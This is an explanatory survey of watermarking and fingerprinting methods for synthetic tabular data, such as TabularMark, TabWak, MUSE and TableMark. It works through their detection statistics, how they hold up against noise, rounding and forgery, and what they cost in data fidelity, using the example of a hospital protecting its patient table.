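He, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Generative Tabular Data*, adapted an idea from text watermarks, where a language model favours words on a secret "green list". Their version for tables works on the part of each number after the decimal point:

1. The owner divides the range from 0 to 1 into 2m equal intervals and groups neighbouring intervals into m pairs.
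2. The secret key picks one interval from each pair at random and makes it green. The other is red.
3. If a value's decimal part is in a green interval, it stays as it is. If not, the program replaces it with a random number from the nearest green interval.

With m = 5, each interval is 0.1 wide. If 0.2 to 0.3 is red and 0.3 to 0.4 is green, a value of 0.21 might become 0.31. In practice, He and colleagues first rescale each column to a standard deviation of 1 and set m to at least 1,000, so no value moves by more than a thousandth of a standard deviation. For blood sugar readings with a standard deviation of 3 mmol/L, the largest change would be 0.003 mmol/L. Such changes are small compared with the generator's errors. On California housing data, the synthetic table was about 55 times further from the real data than from its marked version.

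The detector needs the key but not the original table. It counts the values that fall in green intervals. An unmarked value has about an even chance of doing so, so for n values, of which g are green, the score is

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

Among 1,000 unmarked values, about 500 should be green, with a standard deviation of about 15.8. A count of 580 gives a z-score of about 5.1, which would occur by chance in fewer than one in a million unmarked columns. To test several columns together, He and colleagues square the z-scores and add them. They prove that, if the intervals are narrow enough, the columns' green counts behave as if they were independent, even when the columns are correlated.

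In tests with three generators and six public datasets, the detector's AUC was at least 0.999 every time. Models trained on the marked rows predicted almost as well as models trained on the rows before marking. The largest drop was from 0.575 to 0.554 in the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

If all 1,000 values start out green and someone adds noise that re-randomises 90% of them, the other 100 stay green and about half of the 900 land in green intervals by chance. The table then has about 550 green values and a z of about 3.2. In general, if a share r of n values is left unchanged, the expected z is r√n. With 5% unchanged, 1,000 values give a z of only 1.6, but 20,000 values give 7.1. This explains why the watermark survived when He and colleagues added noise to 95% of the values in large tables.

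However, an attacker who can add noise to 95% of the values can add it to all of them. To keep the data useful in the tests on public datasets, He and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation one hundredth of the column's. That is still about 20 times the width of an interval when m is 1,000. Adding the same noise to the remaining 5% would have brought z down to about zero with little further harm to the data. Zhao and colleagues also list poor resistance to noise among this method's weaknesses.

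Ordinary rounding has the same effect. Laboratories often report blood sugar to one decimal place, while the intervals in the example are only 0.0015 mmol/L wide. Rounding can also cause false detections, because the test assumes a smooth distribution. Suppose 1,000 unmarked readings take only 100 different values, each shared by ten patients. Each group of ten is then either all green or all red, so the green count varies about three times as much as the formula assumes. A detector set to flag 5% of unmarked columns would flag about 30%.

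He et al. address this with a preliminary check that excludes columns whose green share is too far from half, which rules out categories and coarse numbers. In the hospital's table, only blood sugar could carry the watermark, and only if the published values had several decimal places.

### Using one column to mark another

If every column uses the same green list, an attacker can forge the watermark by copying decimals from a marked table into another one. In *Adaptive and Robust Watermark for Generative Tabular Data*, Ngo, Scott and colleagues (2024) tried this on He and colleagues' scheme. Once they had processed about 40% of a fresh synthetic table, the detector reported it as marked. Someone could use this to pass off worthless data as the hospital's.

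Ngo and colleagues at JPMorgan make the green list for one column depend on another column. The owner first arranges the columns in pairs, such as age and blood sugar. The program divides the age column into intervals and hashes their midpoints. The result seeds a random number generator, which chooses the green intervals for blood sugar. The program then moves each blood sugar value into a nearby green interval, as before. Copied decimals did not fool this detector, even after the researchers had processed the whole table.

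The detector uses the same z-score but may not know which columns form a pair. With ten pairs, it may have to test each of ten marked columns against ten possible partners. A hundred tests at the usual 5% level would produce about five false alarms on unmarked data, so the researchers divide 5% by 100, which raises the z needed from about 1.6 to 3.3. The columns the method uses must all be numeric, and it marks only half of them.

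The final version (Ngo, Ray and colleagues, 2026) appeared at a conference in August under the same title. Among other results, the 2024 version proves a limit on how far the method can move a value. Because the key colours each interval at random, several red ones may lie side by side, and a value in the middle has to move further. For N rows, k pairs and b intervals, no value moves more than log₂(Nk/δ)/b of the column's range, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 50,000 rows, two pairs, 100 intervals and δ = 5%, the limit is about 21% of the range. Nearly all values move much less, but the theorem does not rule out a large change to a few patients' values.

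Another theorem concerns analysts who drop columns that contribute little to a prediction. The detector needs both columns of a pair, so Ngo and colleagues pair columns of similar importance, which tend to be kept or dropped together. If the analyst keeps at most half of the columns, this preserves at least twice as many pairs as random pairing. But the owner must guess what buyers will want to predict, because an insurer predicting costs may rank the hospital's columns differently from a university studying readmission.

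The researchers calculate the chance that truncation, which cuts off digits after a certain decimal place, moves a value out of its green interval. Wider intervals lower this chance but require larger edits. The researchers recommend intervals as wide as the last digit kept, such as 0.01 for two decimals, so that a truncated value stays in its interval. Ordinary rounding is a little more harmful because it moves about half of the values up into the next interval. About three quarters of the values would still be green, which is enough to detect the watermark easily in a large table.

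The last result concerns an attacker who submits tables to the detector and learns the scheme from its answers. The number of submissions needed is at most roughly proportional to the number of rows times columns times intervals. For 50,000 rows, four columns and 100 intervals, that product is 20 million, before some smaller factors. Because this is an upper limit, a cleverer attacker might need far fewer. The researchers sensibly suggest that owners allow far fewer queries than this, but the theorem does not show that any particular cap is safe. The limit is the same for the simpler scheme of He and colleagues.

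### Noise in a few hundred cells

An owner can mark a small number of secret cells instead of every value in a column. *TabularMark* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2024) chooses these cells at random. For each one, it uses a secret seed to divide the range of permitted changes, from −p to p, into hundreds of small green and red intervals, then adds a random amount from a green interval to the cell. In a column of categories, it splits the categories into green and red and replaces the entry with a green one.

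The detector subtracts the original table's value from each chosen cell in the suspect table, checks whether the difference is green, and calculates z as before, with n now the number of chosen cells. If 30 of 50 differences are green, z is 1.4, below the threshold of 1.96. If somebody has shuffled or deleted rows, the detector matches the rows to the original by comparing the leading digits of two or three other columns.

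The main test used a public dataset with more than half a million records of forest land, each labelled with its type of tree cover. Zheng and colleagues marked a few hundred labels, which gave a z of 18.6. For the three cover types they report, the F1 score of a model trained on the marked data fell by at most 0.003. After they deleted 80% of the rows at random, z was still 4.6 when the detector matched rows on two columns and 8.2 when it used three.

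An attacker who doesn't know which cells are marked has to change a large share of the column to erase the watermark. Randomly changing 60% of the labels left z at 3.7. Changing 80% erased the watermark, but the F1 score for one cover type fell from 0.94 to 0.06, so the table would have had little resale value.

This protection is strongest when the marked column is the one that buyers want to predict. In another test, on simulated numbers, the marked column was one of two used to make the prediction. Adding noise to 80% of its cells lowered z to about 0.5 but reduced accuracy only from 0.956 to 0.888, a loss some buyers might accept. The watermark itself had already lowered accuracy from 0.977 to 0.956, because 300 of the 2,000 rows carried large amounts of noise.

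Cui and Bi found the method much more fragile. When they kept a random 75% of the rows, it detected at most 3% of the marked tables, probably because their tables had only one column, so the detector had no other columns to match rows with. The hospital's table would fall between the two cases. It has five columns, but many patients share the same age, sex and medication, so the detector could easily match the wrong rows.

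Only someone with the unmarked original can run the test, so a data marketplace could not check the broker's rows unless the hospital shared that table. A hospital can easily store one extra copy, but Zhao and colleagues point out that storage becomes costly for a service that generates many tables.

### A pattern across each row

Zhao and colleagues designed TAB-DRW to handle numbers and categories together without the original table. The scheme first rescales every column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and makes skewed columns more symmetrical. It then applies the discrete Fourier transform to each row, which rewrites the row's values as a sum of waves. Most of these waves have a sine part that is either positive or negative, and the watermark is a secret pattern of those signs. A row with p columns has (p − 1)/2 usable signs, rounded down, so a row with 11 columns has five.

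A table with three columns has only one sign. If the columns are age, blood sugar and blood pressure, the sign depends only on whether the patient's rescaled blood pressure is higher than the rescaled blood sugar. Suppose blood sugar is 0.2 and blood pressure is 0.6, but the secret pattern requires the opposite order. A full reversal would swap the two numbers. In their main tests, Zhao and colleagues use a gentler setting that reverses the difference and halves it, so blood sugar becomes 0.5 and blood pressure 0.3, and their sum stays the same. In wider tables, the program leaves the larger sine parts unchanged, since reversing them would distort the row most. Finally, it undoes the rescaling and rounds categories to valid entries.

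Each row's secret bits come from the row itself, so the owner does not have to store them. The key selects some columns, the program adds up the row's values in them, and how that total ranks against the other rows' totals determines the bits. A small edit rarely moves a row far in the ranking, and neighbouring groups of ranks have nearly the same bits. A selective extract could cause more trouble, because if the broker kept only patients over 70, a row's rank within the extract might be very different from its rank in the full table.

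The detector recalculates the bits, counts the signs that agree with them, and compares the average with that of unmarked data. Zhao and colleagues compared the z-scores of several methods on samples of 1,000 synthetic rows:

| Dataset | Green list (He and colleagues) | TabularMark (Zheng and colleagues) | TAB-DRW (Zhao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 7.3 | 9.7 | 12.8 |
| Magic | 77.1 | 9.7 | 27.3 |
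| Shoppers | 17.8 | 10.3 | 18.2 |
| Default | 12.1 | 9.5 | 16.0 |

The green list did best by far on Magic, probably because nearly all of that dataset's columns are continuous measurements. TAB-DRW had the highest score on the other three datasets. At a strict threshold of 6, it detected every marked sample and flagged no unmarked ones, while TabularMark missed about one in ten marked samples. Models trained on TAB-DRW's output scored at most 0.011 lower than models trained on unmarked synthetic data.

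Cui and Bi got worse results for TAB-DRW. On bank marketing data, it detected 80% of marked tables with 2,000 rows and 40% when only a quarter of the rows remained. The two groups used different datasets and settings, and each was comparing its own method with competing ones, so neither set of figures ranks the methods neutrally. The hospital would do better to test the candidates on its own table.

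### STAMP and detection from a single row

In the tests so far, a single green value gives a z of only 1, which proves nothing. Cui and Bi introduced STAMP (Single-observation Tabular Attribution and Marking Procedure) in July 2026. It takes a different approach and is meant to work even on one row.

To mark a column, the program goes through these steps for each value x:

1. It converts x to its rank F(x), a number between 0 and 1. If 70% of patients have lower blood sugar, the rank is 0.70.
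2. It adds a secret random number e and stores that number. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with long tails, and its scale b sets its typical size.
3. It converts the sum back to a rank with a function G, the known distribution of such sums.
4. It releases the value that has this new rank in the original column.

The released value is F⁻¹(G(F(x) + e)). Suppose b is 1 and the secret number for the patient at rank 0.70 is 1.30. G converts the sum, 2.00, to a rank of about 0.88, so the program releases a blood sugar value higher than about 88% of the others. Individual values can change a lot, but the new ranks are still evenly spread, so the column keeps nearly the same distribution. For later columns, the program finds the original row closest to the values it has already marked and bases the next value on that row, which keeps the columns roughly consistent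 with each other.

The detector reverses the calculation. It converts 0.88 back to 2.00, subtracts the stored 1.30, and gets 0.70. This is between 0 and 1, so it could be a real rank, and the value passes. Somebody may have shuffled the rows, so the detector tries every stored number for that column and accepts the value if any of them gives a result between 0 and 1. It classifies a table as marked only if every value in every column passes. An unaltered marked value always passes, so the true positive rate is 100% by design.

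Unmarked values can pass by coincidence. For example, a sum of 2.00 fits any stored number between 1 and 2. Increasing b spreads out the stored numbers, which makes coincidences rarer. Cui and Bi tested this on health survey records from 2,277 people. Given a single row, the detector correctly rejected only 12% of unmarked rows with b = 1, but 99% with b = 16. In simulated tables of three to seven columns, it rejected between 5% and 59% with b = 2.5, and at least 99.6% with b = 32. One row can therefore be enough at the higher values of b, although a false positive rate near 1% would be a problem for anyone scanning thousands of rows one by one.

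Cui and Bi also report perfect detection from a single number with b = 1, which is hard to reconcile with their published rule. For an unmarked value in the middle of the column, the rule accepts any stored number between −0.5 and 0.5. About 39% of the noise falls in that range, so the rule would accept nearly 200 of 500 stored numbers. The detector should therefore flag almost every ordinary value, marked or not.

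Strong noise leaves the marked values only weakly related to the originals. Even with b = 1, the average size of the noise equals the whole range of the ranks. For evenly spread values, the formula implies a correlation of only about 0.24 between originals and marked values. Cui and Bi's table gives 0.895, but the formula yields that figure for the correlation between the marked values and the secret noise, so the table is probably mislabelled. With b = 16, the correlation between originals and marked values is close to zero, and the program in effect draws a new patient from the same population. This may be acceptable for synthetic rows, which describe nobody, but not for real records that a doctor might look up.

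The marked data can still be useful for prediction. A model trained on marked survey records predicted diabetes in real people with an AUC of 0.773, compared with 0.809 for a model trained on the original records. That result is for b = 1, but reliable detection from one row needed b = 16.

STAMP also requires the owner to store a secret number for every value. For the hospital's five columns, that would be at least 250,000 numbers, and more in practice because the method splits a column with ten medications into nine yes-or-no columns. The detector also needs the function F, which the program builds from the original data, so the owner in effect keeps the table as well.

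Discrete columns create a more awkward problem. The program first turns whole numbers into decimals by subtracting a random fraction, so a readmission value of 1 might become 0.37. It leaves the marked values as decimals because rounding them would discard much of the information the detector uses. Cui and Bi say that users can round up when they need categories, but a rounded copy no longer has the decimals the detector needs. The broker would want to round the values anyway, since customers would be suspicious of a readmission column full of decimals.

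Requiring every value to pass also makes the test fragile. If the broker added one invented row with an extreme blood sugar reading that matched none of the stored numbers, the whole table would test as unmarked. The hospital could avoid this by testing rows separately, but it would then have to decide how many matches to require. Cui and Bi tested only removing rows and left deliberate attacks to future work.

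### What the edits do to an analysis

Most of these papers measure harm with summaries of the whole table, such as model accuracy or the distance between two distributions. Analysts also ask simpler questions, such as how many patients over 60 take a certain drug. *TableMark* compared several watermarks on thousands of such queries and measured each answer's error as a share of the count in the original data.

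One of the datasets, Phishing, has only categorical columns, so TabularMark had to edit one of those. For queries that matched about 20% of the rows, counts from the unmarked synthetic data were off by an average of 5.7%, compared with 10.2% after the edits. For queries that matched about 5% of the rows, the error rose from 11.5% to 15.2%. The differences were much smaller on datasets where the researchers could mark a numeric column instead.

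This test was demanding for TabularMark because the researchers had extended it to carry a 32-bit code and changed 15% of the cells in a column, whereas Zheng and colleagues marked a few hundred cells among half a million. The researchers were also comparing it with their own method, which raised the error for broad queries only to 0.060. Still, the result is plausible, because a program can change a blood sugar value slightly but can't do the same to a diagnosis.

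Watermarking can distort small groups the most, because errors in even a small share of the common cases can outnumber the rare ones. Suppose the hospital's 50,000 rows had a diagnosis column with ten categories, and 50 patients had the rarest one. TabularMark changes 1% of the cells, or 500, to random green categories. The replacements would be spread about evenly over the ten diagnoses, so about 50 patients would wrongly receive the rare one. The group would double in size, and a researcher studying which drugs these patients take would get about half the data from people without the diagnosis. Yet fewer than 1% of all diagnoses in the column would be wrong, so an overall accuracy score might hardly change.

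The other methods carry different risks. The green list does almost no harm here, since it leaves categories unchanged and changes numbers only slightly. Only patients whose values are within 0.003 mmol/L of a diagnostic cut-off could cross it. Zhao and colleagues prove that TAB-DRW leaves the average of each rescaled column unchanged across all rows, but the average for 50 patients with a rare disease could still shift. The proof also doesn't cover the final rounding. STAMP preserves distributions more closely as the number of rows grows, so it offers little assurance for a group with very few rows.

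Researchers have done some testing on smaller groups, but not on very small ones. The narrowest queries in *TableMark* matched about 1% of the rows, or roughly 100 records in the Phishing data. Unmarked synthetic data already had an error of 0.269 on these queries, so a count of 100 would typically be wrong by 27 before anyone added a watermark. TabularMark's edits added between 0.030 and 0.045 to the error across the three query sizes. At this scale, the generator causes more error than the watermark, and a researcher interested in rare patients should be wary of the synthetic table with or without one. Zheng and colleagues report F1 scores for separate types of forest, which is close to a subgroup test, and Zhao and colleagues include a case study of columns with few possible values, such as gender, but neither study measures the effect on a group of 50 patients.

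The hospital could run that test before releasing anything. It has both versions of the table, so it can compare the count of every diagnosis and the averages for any group that researchers are likely to study. If a rare group changes too much, the hospital can try another key, or leave the diagnosis column unmarked and mark only blood sugar. Marking only blood sugar would leave fewer marked values to detect, and the broker could remove them all by deleting that column.

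## Watermarks built into data generation

The operator adds a generation-time watermark while the generator is running, so the finished rows need no edits. The operator can choose the random numbers from which the generator makes each row, as in TabWak, or choose which of the generated rows to release, as in MUSE.

### How TabWak hides a key in random numbers

TabSyn, the generator in the hospital example, makes each row by removing noise from a short list of random numbers and decoding the result. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *TabWak*, leave the trained model as it is and control only whether each starting number is positive or negative. For a row with eight starting numbers, the program works as follows:

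1. It tosses a fair coin four times and gets, say, 0110.
2. It copies the result to make eight bits, 01100110. Zhu and colleagues call this self-cloning.
3. It shuffles the eight bits into an order that the secret key determines. The order is the same for every row.
4. For each 0 it draws a negative number from the Gaussian distribution, and for each 1 a positive number.
5. The generator turns the eight numbers into a row as usual.

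The detector runs the generator backwards to estimate the starting numbers. It reads their signs as bits, undoes the shuffle, and compares the first four bits with the last four. If the estimates are good, all four pairs match in a marked row, while each pair in an unmarked row matches about half the time. The detector averages the share of matches over all rows and compares it with the average for unmarked rows. An outsider without the key would not know which numbers to pair.

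The rows stay varied because the program tosses the coins again for each one. A table with five columns might need 20 starting numbers per row, which allows 1,024 patterns of signs, and the size of each number is still random. Each number on its own follows the Gaussian distribution that the generator requires.

Zhu and colleagues compared TabWak with Gaussian Shading, an image watermark that they adapted to use the same secret pattern for every row, which made the rows too similar. On Adult, a public dataset about people's incomes, they measured how hard it was for a classifier to tell synthetic rows from real ones, with higher scores meaning harder. Unmarked rows scored 0.653, TabWak's 0.661 and Gaussian Shading's 0.023. Using a different secret pattern for each row would restore the variety, but detection would then require matching each row to its pattern, and anyone could prevent that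 by sorting the file. TabWak compares numbers only within a row, so the order of the rows does not matter.

However, two starting numbers with matching signs have a correlation of about 0.64, while ordinary random numbers would have none. Someone with a copy of the trained generator and many marked rows could run the rows backwards through it, look for positions whose signs agree too often, and work out the secret pairing. This is another reason for the hospital to keep the trained model private.

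### Detecting TabWak after edits

The estimated starting numbers contain errors, and even a small error can change the sign of a number close to zero. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a "valid bit" detector, which checks a pair only if its first number is in the lowest or highest quarter of the distribution. These numbers are normally at least 0.67 from zero, so their signs are more reliable.

They tested both detectors on tables from four datasets after three kinds of damage: deleting three columns, deleting 20% of the cells, and adding noise with a standard deviation of 20% of each numeric value. The detector needs complete rows, so they filled the gaps with unmarked values. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the valid-bit detector reached a true positive rate of 100% in all 12 tests, with 200 rows in 11 of them and fewer than 300 in the other. The basic detector's true positive rate was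 below 50% in seven of the tests. Shuffling the rows had almost no effect, and deleting a fifth of them had only a small effect.

A fifth dataset, not part of those 12 tests, gave much weaker results. It contains medical records of 768 women and is the closest of the five to the hospital's data. With 5,000 synthetic rows, the average z-score was 7.9 before any edits and 3.6 after 20% of the cells were deleted. Because z grows with the square root of the number of rows, 300 rows with the same deletions would give about 0.9, well below the 3.1 or so required for a false positive rate of 0.1%.

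Oddly, adding 20% noise to the Adult table raised z from 28 to 64, although noise cannot add evidence of a key. The noise may have distorted the estimated starting numbers so much that their signs agreed for other reasons. If so, an unmarked table with the same noise might also score highly. Zhu and colleagues calculated their baseline from 500,000 unmarked rows but do not mention adding noise to them. The hospital would need to test edited, unmarked tables before accusing anyone.

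An attacker who has the generator can weaken the watermark more. In one test, the attacker changed numeric values by up to 20%, choosing changes that would weaken the numbers the valid-bit detector relies on. With 5,000 rows, the detection z-score stayed above 14 on three datasets but fell from 25 to 7 on a fourth and from 7.9 to 2.2 on the medical records.

### Why running a generator backwards is error-prone

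Detecting TabWak means undoing three operations, starting with the last:

- **Restoring the original scale.** Before training, TabSyn replaces each numeric value with a number based on its rank in the column, and it reverses this when it releases a row. Several internal numbers can lead to the same published value, such as an age of 63, so the detector can't tell which of them the generator produced.
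- **Decoding.** The decoder has no exact reverse. The detector starts with a guess and adjusts it until the decoder's output resembles the row, but it may settle on the wrong numbers.
- **Removing noise.** TabWak uses a sampler called DDIM, which always produces the same output from the same starting numbers. To go backwards, each step needs the network's noise estimate for a point that the detector has not yet reached, so the detector uses the estimate for the current point. This works well only if the steps are small, and TabWak takes 1,000 of them.

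*MUSE* measures how these errors add up, using 100 tables of 100 Adult rows each and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector found every marked table when it had to reverse only the noise removal, 24% when it also had to reverse the decoder, and 7% when it had to reverse all three operations. TabWak's published code avoids the rank problem by storing the original data, but this doesn't help when the detector has only the file being tested.

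This test comes from a paper proposing a competing method, and its tables had only 100 rows, whereas the valid-bit detector needed 200 in most of Zhu and colleagues' tests. But a third group also got mixed results. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TAB-DRW*, ran TabWak's published code on 1,000 rows of online shopping data and got a z of 4.1, whereas Zhu and colleagues had reported 15.5. On credit card data the two groups nearly agreed, with 10.5 and 10.1. Detection apparently depends heavily on the particular trained model, so the hospital would have to measure it on its own model.

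### How MUSE marks rows by selecting them

MUSE, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, generates two or more candidates for each row of a table. A function with a secret key gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1, and the program keeps the one with the highest score, choosing at random if there is a tie. Discarding the other candidates is practical because a table row takes far less computation to generate than an image. The method never runs the generator backwards.

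To score a candidate row, the program ranks the row's values against the training data and selects the columns with the lowest, middle and highest ranks. It hashes those three values with the key and uses the result to pick a score of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The same values and key always give the same score, so the detector can recalculate it from the released row. The scores look random to anyone without the key. *RINTAW* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had already used selected column values as seeds in this way.

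Suppose the generator produces two candidate rows for a hospital's table: a 63-year-old woman on metformin with a blood sugar of 8.1 mmol/L, and a 71-year-old man on insulin with 10.4 mmol/L. If the woman's row scores 0 and the man's scores 1, the man's row goes into the table. Four pairs of scores are equally likely (0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, 1 and 1), and the kept row scores 1 in three of them. Selection therefore raises the average score from 0.5 to 0.75. With m candidates, the average is 1 − 0.5ᵐ, or 0.875 for three.

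As with other watermarks, the evidence builds up over many rows. In a table of N rows, selection between two candidates adds 0.25N rows that score 1, and the standard deviation under chance is 0.5√N, so the expected z is 0.5√N:

| Rows | Rows scoring 1 if unmarked | Rows scoring 1 if marked | Expected z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10, give or take 2 | 15 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 50, give or take 5 | 75 | 5 |
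| 400 | 200, give or take 10 | 300 | 10 |
| 20,000 | 10,000, give or take 71 | 15,000 | 71 |

*MUSE* includes a formula for the number of candidates an owner needs. For a false positive rate of 0.01%, two candidates are enough for tables of at least 300 rows, and a table of 100 rows needs four. The proof limits the chance that an unmarked table outscores a marked one (1 minus the AUC), not the share of unmarked tables that pass a fixed threshold. This difference matters little in practice, because 300 rows already give an expected z-score of 8.7.

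The formula for z assumes that candidates rarely share the same values. With 1,000 rows and two candidates, it predicts a z of 15.8. Zhao and colleagues measured that value on Magic, where nearly all columns are continuous, but only 6.7 on Adult, which has many categories. When two candidates have the same values in the chosen columns, they get the same score, so choosing between them adds no evidence. The hospital's table has mostly coarse columns, so its results would probably be closer to those for Adult.

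Repeated values can also distort the data. Selection can change how often common combinations appear, although it does not create invalid entries as editing can, because every candidate comes from the generator. If the program always hashed sex, medication and readmission, there would be only 40 combinations, each with a fixed score. If about half of the rows scored 1, choosing between two candidates would make the combinations that scored 1 1.5 times as common and the others half as common. This could badly mislead a researcher comparing readmission rates for two drugs. Varying the columns from row to row reduces this problem.

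As a further safeguard, the program can record which combinations it has used and give repeats a random score. In a test on 100 rows from the Adult dataset, this made the marked data harder to distinguish from real data, with the score rising from 0.883 to 0.940 (1 means indistinguishable). It also lowered the detection z-score from 7.3 to 4.8, because fewer rows carried the mark.

### Does MUSE reduce distortion by 84–88%?

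The ICLR abstract of *MUSE* claims that the method reduces distortion in fidelity measures by 84–88% compared with unnamed "best performing baselines". The first version, from May 2025, claimed 81–89%. Its main table compares MUSE with TabWak and two image watermarks, so the baseline is probably TabWak.

Distortion here means how much a watermark lowers a table's fidelity scores. In the 2025 version, the score on the Adult dataset for how well individual columns match the real data was 0.994 without a watermark, 0.979 with MUSE and 0.935 with TabWak. MUSE lowered the score about a quarter as much as TabWak did on Adult, and less than a tenth as much on credit card data.

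Much of this gap seems to come from using different samplers. The unmarked rows came from TabSyn's usual sampler, whereas TabWak has to use DDIM. When Zhu and colleagues used DDIM for both, unmarked Adult rows scored 0.933 and TabWak's rows 0.932, so the watermark itself barely lowered the score. Zhao and colleagues ran MUSE and TabWak with the same DDIM sampler on five datasets. The two methods' scores on this measure never differed by more than 0.009, and each method scored higher on two datasets.

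MUSE may still have a practical advantage over TabWak, since an owner who chooses TabWak must also accept its sampler. But the comparison does not show that selecting rows distorts data 84–88% less than controlling the starting numbers does. MUSE also had no such lead over watermarks added by editing data after generation. In the MUSE paper's tests on the Adult dataset, the green list of He and colleagues scored 0.987 and TabularMark scored 0.983, both slightly better than MUSE.

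### Choosing between the two

| | TabWak | MUSE |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner must control | The starting numbers and sampler of a latent diffusion model | Which rows to release |
| What the detector needs | The key, the trained generator and scores for unmarked rows | The key and the column distributions used for ranking |
| Columns that can be marked | Numbers and categories, through the starting numbers | Numbers and categories, three per row |
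| Denoising steps per released row in tests | 1,000 | 100 (two candidates, 50 steps each) |
| Work to check a row | A search for the decoder's input, then 1,000 backward steps | One hash |

MUSE works with any generator that can produce rows repeatedly. On 100-row tables from three types of generator, z was between 7.3 and 7.5. The owner can also apply it to an existing table. If the contractor had delivered 100,000 unmarked rows, the hospital could have grouped them in pairs and kept one from each to get 50,000 marked rows, without editing any rows or having access to the generator. But TabWak needs a latent diffusion model such as TabSyn, and the operator must apply it while generating the rows.

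If a data marketplace wanted to screen tables for TabWak's watermark itself, the hospital would have to share the trained generator, which could reveal something about the patients. With MUSE, the hospital would have to share only the key and a summary of each column. These are much easier to share, although anyone with the key can also use it to mark other data.

Neither method is consistently better at surviving ordinary edits. Zhao and colleagues tested both on 5,000 rows from each of five datasets, with a strict detection threshold of z = 6. Shuffling rows did not weaken either watermark, and randomly deleting rows had little effect. Deleting columns weakened MUSE on all five datasets, because the detector cannot recalculate a score if one of the three values is missing. Its z-scores fell from 15–35 to 6–11. After the same edit, TabWak's z-score was 18 on one dataset but 0 on another.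 Random noise nearly erased TabWak's watermark on two datasets and had a modest effect on the other three, while MUSE stayed above 6 on all five. On a dataset of mostly continuous measurements, coarser rounding reduced MUSE's z-score to 1.9 and TabWak's to 6.6.

The broker's new column names would not affect either detector once the hospital had worked out which column was which. With MUSE, the expected z for the broker's 20,000 rows would be as high as 71. If the broker also rounded the blood sugar values, every row whose score depended on blood sugar would in effect get a new random score. If that was 60% of the rows, z would fall to about 28, which is still overwhelming evidence of the watermark. The hospital could avoid this loss by rounding the values itself before selecting the rows. The many repeated values in the hospital's other columns would lower both z values.

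### Generators that don't cooperate

A positive result from either detector is evidence that someone used a particular key to generate or select the rows. The hospital would still need its own records to link that key to the contractor's work in March 2025. Both methods give only a yes-or-no answer, whereas *TableMark* encodes which buyer received a copy.

Both methods work only if whoever runs the generator applies them. Neither changes the trained model, so anyone who has a copy, or trains one from TabSyn's public code, can generate data without the watermark. They can draw ordinary random numbers instead of TabWak's, or release the first candidate instead of the highest-scoring one. Some image watermarks are trained into the model itself, which makes them harder to leave out. A licensee could also train a new generator on the hospital's marked rows and run it without either method. *RaMark*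 (2026) proposes a watermark intended to survive such retraining.

A company can watermark everything it releases if it keeps its generator on its own servers and supplies only rows, but it loses this control if it hands over the generator. Similarly, the hospital could require a watermark in its contract with the contractor, supply the key, and run the detector on the 50,000 rows before licensing them. This would confirm that the delivered table was marked, but the contractor could still have kept unmarked rows from the same generator.

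## Identifying which recipient leaked a copy

To identify which of its three customers leaked a copy, the hospital must put a different code, often called a fingerprint, in each copy and record who received it, because a shared watermark would not distinguish between them. Two bits are enough to number three customers, and ten are enough for 1,000. Practical codes are longer so that the owner can still recognise one after edits have changed a few of its bits.

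### How TableMark stores a code in group sizes

*TableMark* hides each buyer's code in the number of rows of each kind. It needs a generator that can produce rows of a requested kind, so the contractor would have to train one for the purpose:

1. A neural network turns each original row into a short list of numbers, and a second program sorts the rows into 256 clusters, or groups of similar rows. In the hospital's table, one cluster might contain older men on insulin with high blood sugar.
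2. For a 32-bit code, the program selects the 64 clusters whose sizes are most alike and uses a secret key to arrange them in 32 pairs.
3. Each pair holds one bit. If the first cluster is smaller than the second, the bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. The program calculates cluster sizes that spell out the buyer's code and stay as close as possible to the original sizes.
5. The generator produces the required number of rows for each cluster.

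The paper illustrates this with the four-bit code 1010. The pairs and bits below are from its example, and the sizes are invented:

| Pair of clusters | Bit | Rows in the buyer's copy |
|---|---|---|
| 17 and 8 | 1 | 186 and 204 |
| 5 and 14 | 0 | 201 and 189 |
| 30 and 25 | 1 | 188 and 203 |
| 15 and 3 | 0 | 206 and 190 |

To read the code from a suspect table, the seller runs the rows through the same network, assigns each row to its nearest cluster and compares the sizes of the two clusters in each pair. The seller then looks for a buyer whose code differs from the result in at most three of the 32 bits. The order of the rows doesn't matter, and the seller doesn't need the original table.

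The program leaves a gap between the two sizes in each pair, because a difference of one row could disappear with a single deletion. Wider gaps make the code harder to remove but move the table further from the original. Setting up the largest table in the tests took about two and a half hours on one computer, and each buyer's copy then took about three minutes.

### How often the wrong buyer would match

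A table that never came from the seller still produces a 32-bit code. Of the 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible codes, 5,489 are close enough to a given buyer's code to count as a match: one is identical, 32 differ in one bit, 496 in two and 4,960 in three. If the unrelated table's code is random, the probability that it matches that buyer is therefore 5,489 / 2³², or about 1.3 in a million.

The risk of a false match grows with the number of buyers. An unrelated table has about a 4 in a million chance of matching one of the hospital's three customers, but about a 1.3 in 1,000 chance of matching one of 1,000 buyers. A marketplace that compared 10,000 unrelated tables with the codes of 1,000 buyers should expect about 13 false matches.

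*TableMark* uses the same formula to decide how many errors to allow. It allows as many as possible while keeping the chance of a false match at or below 1 in 1,000. For 1,000 buyers the limit should be two errors, which gives a false-match chance of about 0.12 in 1,000, but the tests allowed three. The excess is small, though a stricter limit might have lowered the reported accuracy a little.

A more serious problem is the assumption that unmarked tables produce random codes, which is false for the seller's own unmarked data. To limit distortion, the program gives the first buyer the code that the original cluster sizes already produce. If the contractor kept an unmarked table with those cluster sizes and leaked it, the detector would identify the first buyer as the source. The hospital could avoid this by not assigning that code to any buyer. The paper does not measure how often unmarked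 tables match a buyer's code, so the hospital would have to measure this itself.

### Tests with 1,000 possible buyers

The researchers tested the scheme on four public tables, with 1,000 possible buyers and 100 trials for each result. It identified the right buyer every time when the data was unedited. They then changed about 5% of the data by methods such as adding noise, altering categories, and deleting or duplicating rows. In one attack, they guessed which clusters carried the code and deleted rows from half of those clusters. Accuracy stayed between 0.99 and 1.00, although 100 successes in 100 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. Training a new generator on the marked table defeated every scheme in the comparison.

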